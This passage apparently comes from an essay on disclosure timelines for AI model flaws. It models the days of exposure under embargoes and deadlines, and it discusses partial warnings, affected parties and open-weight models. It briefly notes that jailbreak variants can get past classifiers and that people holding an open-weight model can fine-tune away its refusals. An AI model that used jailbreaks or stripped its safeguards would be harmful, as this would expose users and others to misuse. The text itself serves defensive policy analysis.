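| 0.5% | 3 | 91 | Day 92 |
| 5% | 25 | 97 | Day 108 |
| 30% | 106 | 125 | Day 161 |
| 80% | 161 | 162 | Day 180 |

The top row is close to RAND's yearly figure. The 5% row is a little below Chrome's first-month rate, which counts well-meaning finders. The two higher rates are guesses at how high AI might push the rate, and aren't based on measurements.

If the monthly chance of rediscovery is 5%, publication has to bring the repair forward by 72 days to be worth it. At 30%, 19 days are enough. The result of Arora and colleagues suggests that the gain might fall between the two. If publication on day 90 cut the remaining 90 days to 36, the repair would arrive 54 days sooner, on day 126. That is too late to break even at 5%, but at 30% it would leave about 71 exposed days instead of 106.

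The calculation makes four assumptions that are not quite true: publication exposes the flaw completely, every exposed day does equal harm, only the vendor can act, and the deadline has no effect before it expires.

The last assumption biases the comparison against deadlines the most, because their main purpose is to get the repair done before anyone publishes. Suppose that some vendors who would have taken 180 days finish on day 90 because of the deadline, and the rest still take 180. At 5%, the deadline reduces exposure overall if about four in five vendors speed up. At 30%, about one in five is enough. Four in five software vendors might speed up for ordinary bugs, but that share seems very optimistic for flaws that need a new training run.

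Assuming equal daily harm makes publication look better than it is, because one attacker who has found a jailbreak may keep it to himself, whereas thousands of people could try a published one on the first day. A constant rediscovery rate is also doubtful, since the rate could jump when a more capable model comes out and many people use it to search the same targets. A finder might reasonably shorten an embargo after such a release.

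If a classifier stops nine attempts in ten whether or not the flaw is public, it cuts the harm from publishing and from waiting by the same proportion, so the break-even date doesn't change. But if readers of the published prompt can develop variants that get past the classifier, the finder has a stronger reason to wait.

Withholding the prompt makes the biggest difference. Suppose she publishes only a warning on day 90, and this doubles the chance of hostile rediscovery from 5% to 10% per 30 days. If the repair still arrives on day 180, users face about 30 exposed days, compared with 25 if she stays silent and 97 if she publishes everything. The warning would do no more harm than silence if it brought the repair forward to day 165. The doubling is invented, but even with a high estimate of how much a warning helps attackers, it does far less harm than publishing the prompt.

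### Who can act on publication

The calculation leaves out anything that people other than the vendor can do. That is plainly wrong for software, since users install patches and can turn features off, but only the vendor can repair a hosted model.

Other people can still do something, but they need different amounts of information.

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
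| Companies building on the model | Add filters, limit its tools, switch to another model | Which product is affected and what the flaw allows; examples, for a filter |
| Individual users | Disconnect accounts, stop using the product for sensitive work | Which product is affected and what the flaw allows |
| Other vendors | Test and repair their own models | The method |
| People at risk from someone else's misuse | Very little | Nothing that would help them directly |

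Other vendors are the only group that always needs the method, and the finder or a coordinator can send it to them privately. A company that wants to build a filter needs examples, but it could often get them from the vendor under a confidentiality agreement. The main reasons to publish a working prompt are therefore to help research, to let others check the vendor's claims and to put pressure on the vendor.

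Companies use a hosted model through accounts, so its vendor, unlike most software makers, could also warn them directly instead of publishing an advisory. A message to thousands of customers would probably leak within days, so the vendor shouldn't include anything that would be dangerous in public. A warning to a smaller group, such as companies whose agents handle payments, might stay private long enough for them to act.

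It is uncertain how many customers would act on an advisory. Switching models can mean weeks of testing, and a company that hears of a new jailbreak every month may stop paying attention. After an advisory, the vendor could count how many customers turned off the affected tool or changed models within two weeks. If hardly any did, the case for early publication would depend on its effect on vendors alone. Customers who did nothing may still have wanted to know, though, and some may have a legal duty to assess the risk.

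### Open-weight models

 

The developer of an open-weight model can't replace the copies people have already downloaded, so an embargo that lasts until every copy is repaired could continue indefinitely. In the illustrative calculation, if no repair ever reaches the old copies, publishing on day 90 gives up an average of about 500 further days of secrecy at a rediscovery rate of 5% per 30 days, but only about 29 days at a rate of 30%. A long embargo can therefore keep a flaw secret much longer if rediscovery is slow, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it.

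Whether anybody will switch to a corrected model depends on who the flaw harms. If a malicious web page can hijack an agent built on the model, the people running the agent are the victims, so they will want the corrected version. Companies that host the model for others can also add filters. The finder could publish the details once both the corrected version and the filters are available and users have had some time to switch. Thirty days would match Project Zero's old allowance for installing a patch, though that policy is only an analogy here.

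If the flaw is a jailbreak that helps the person running the model do harm, an embargo protects much less. That person can keep the old copy, run it without filters, and train it further until it stops refusing. Secrecy may still be worthwhile because the same jailbreak may work on hosted models, which their vendors can repair. In that case the embargo should follow the hosted vendors' timetable, with a final deadline, and the finder shouldn't extend it in the hope that downloaded copies will disappear.

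A researcher could use download figures to decide when to publish a flaw. If the developer and the main hosting companies reported how quickly users were moving to a corrected version, she could publish once the move had largely stopped, because waiting longer would protect few of the people still running the old one.
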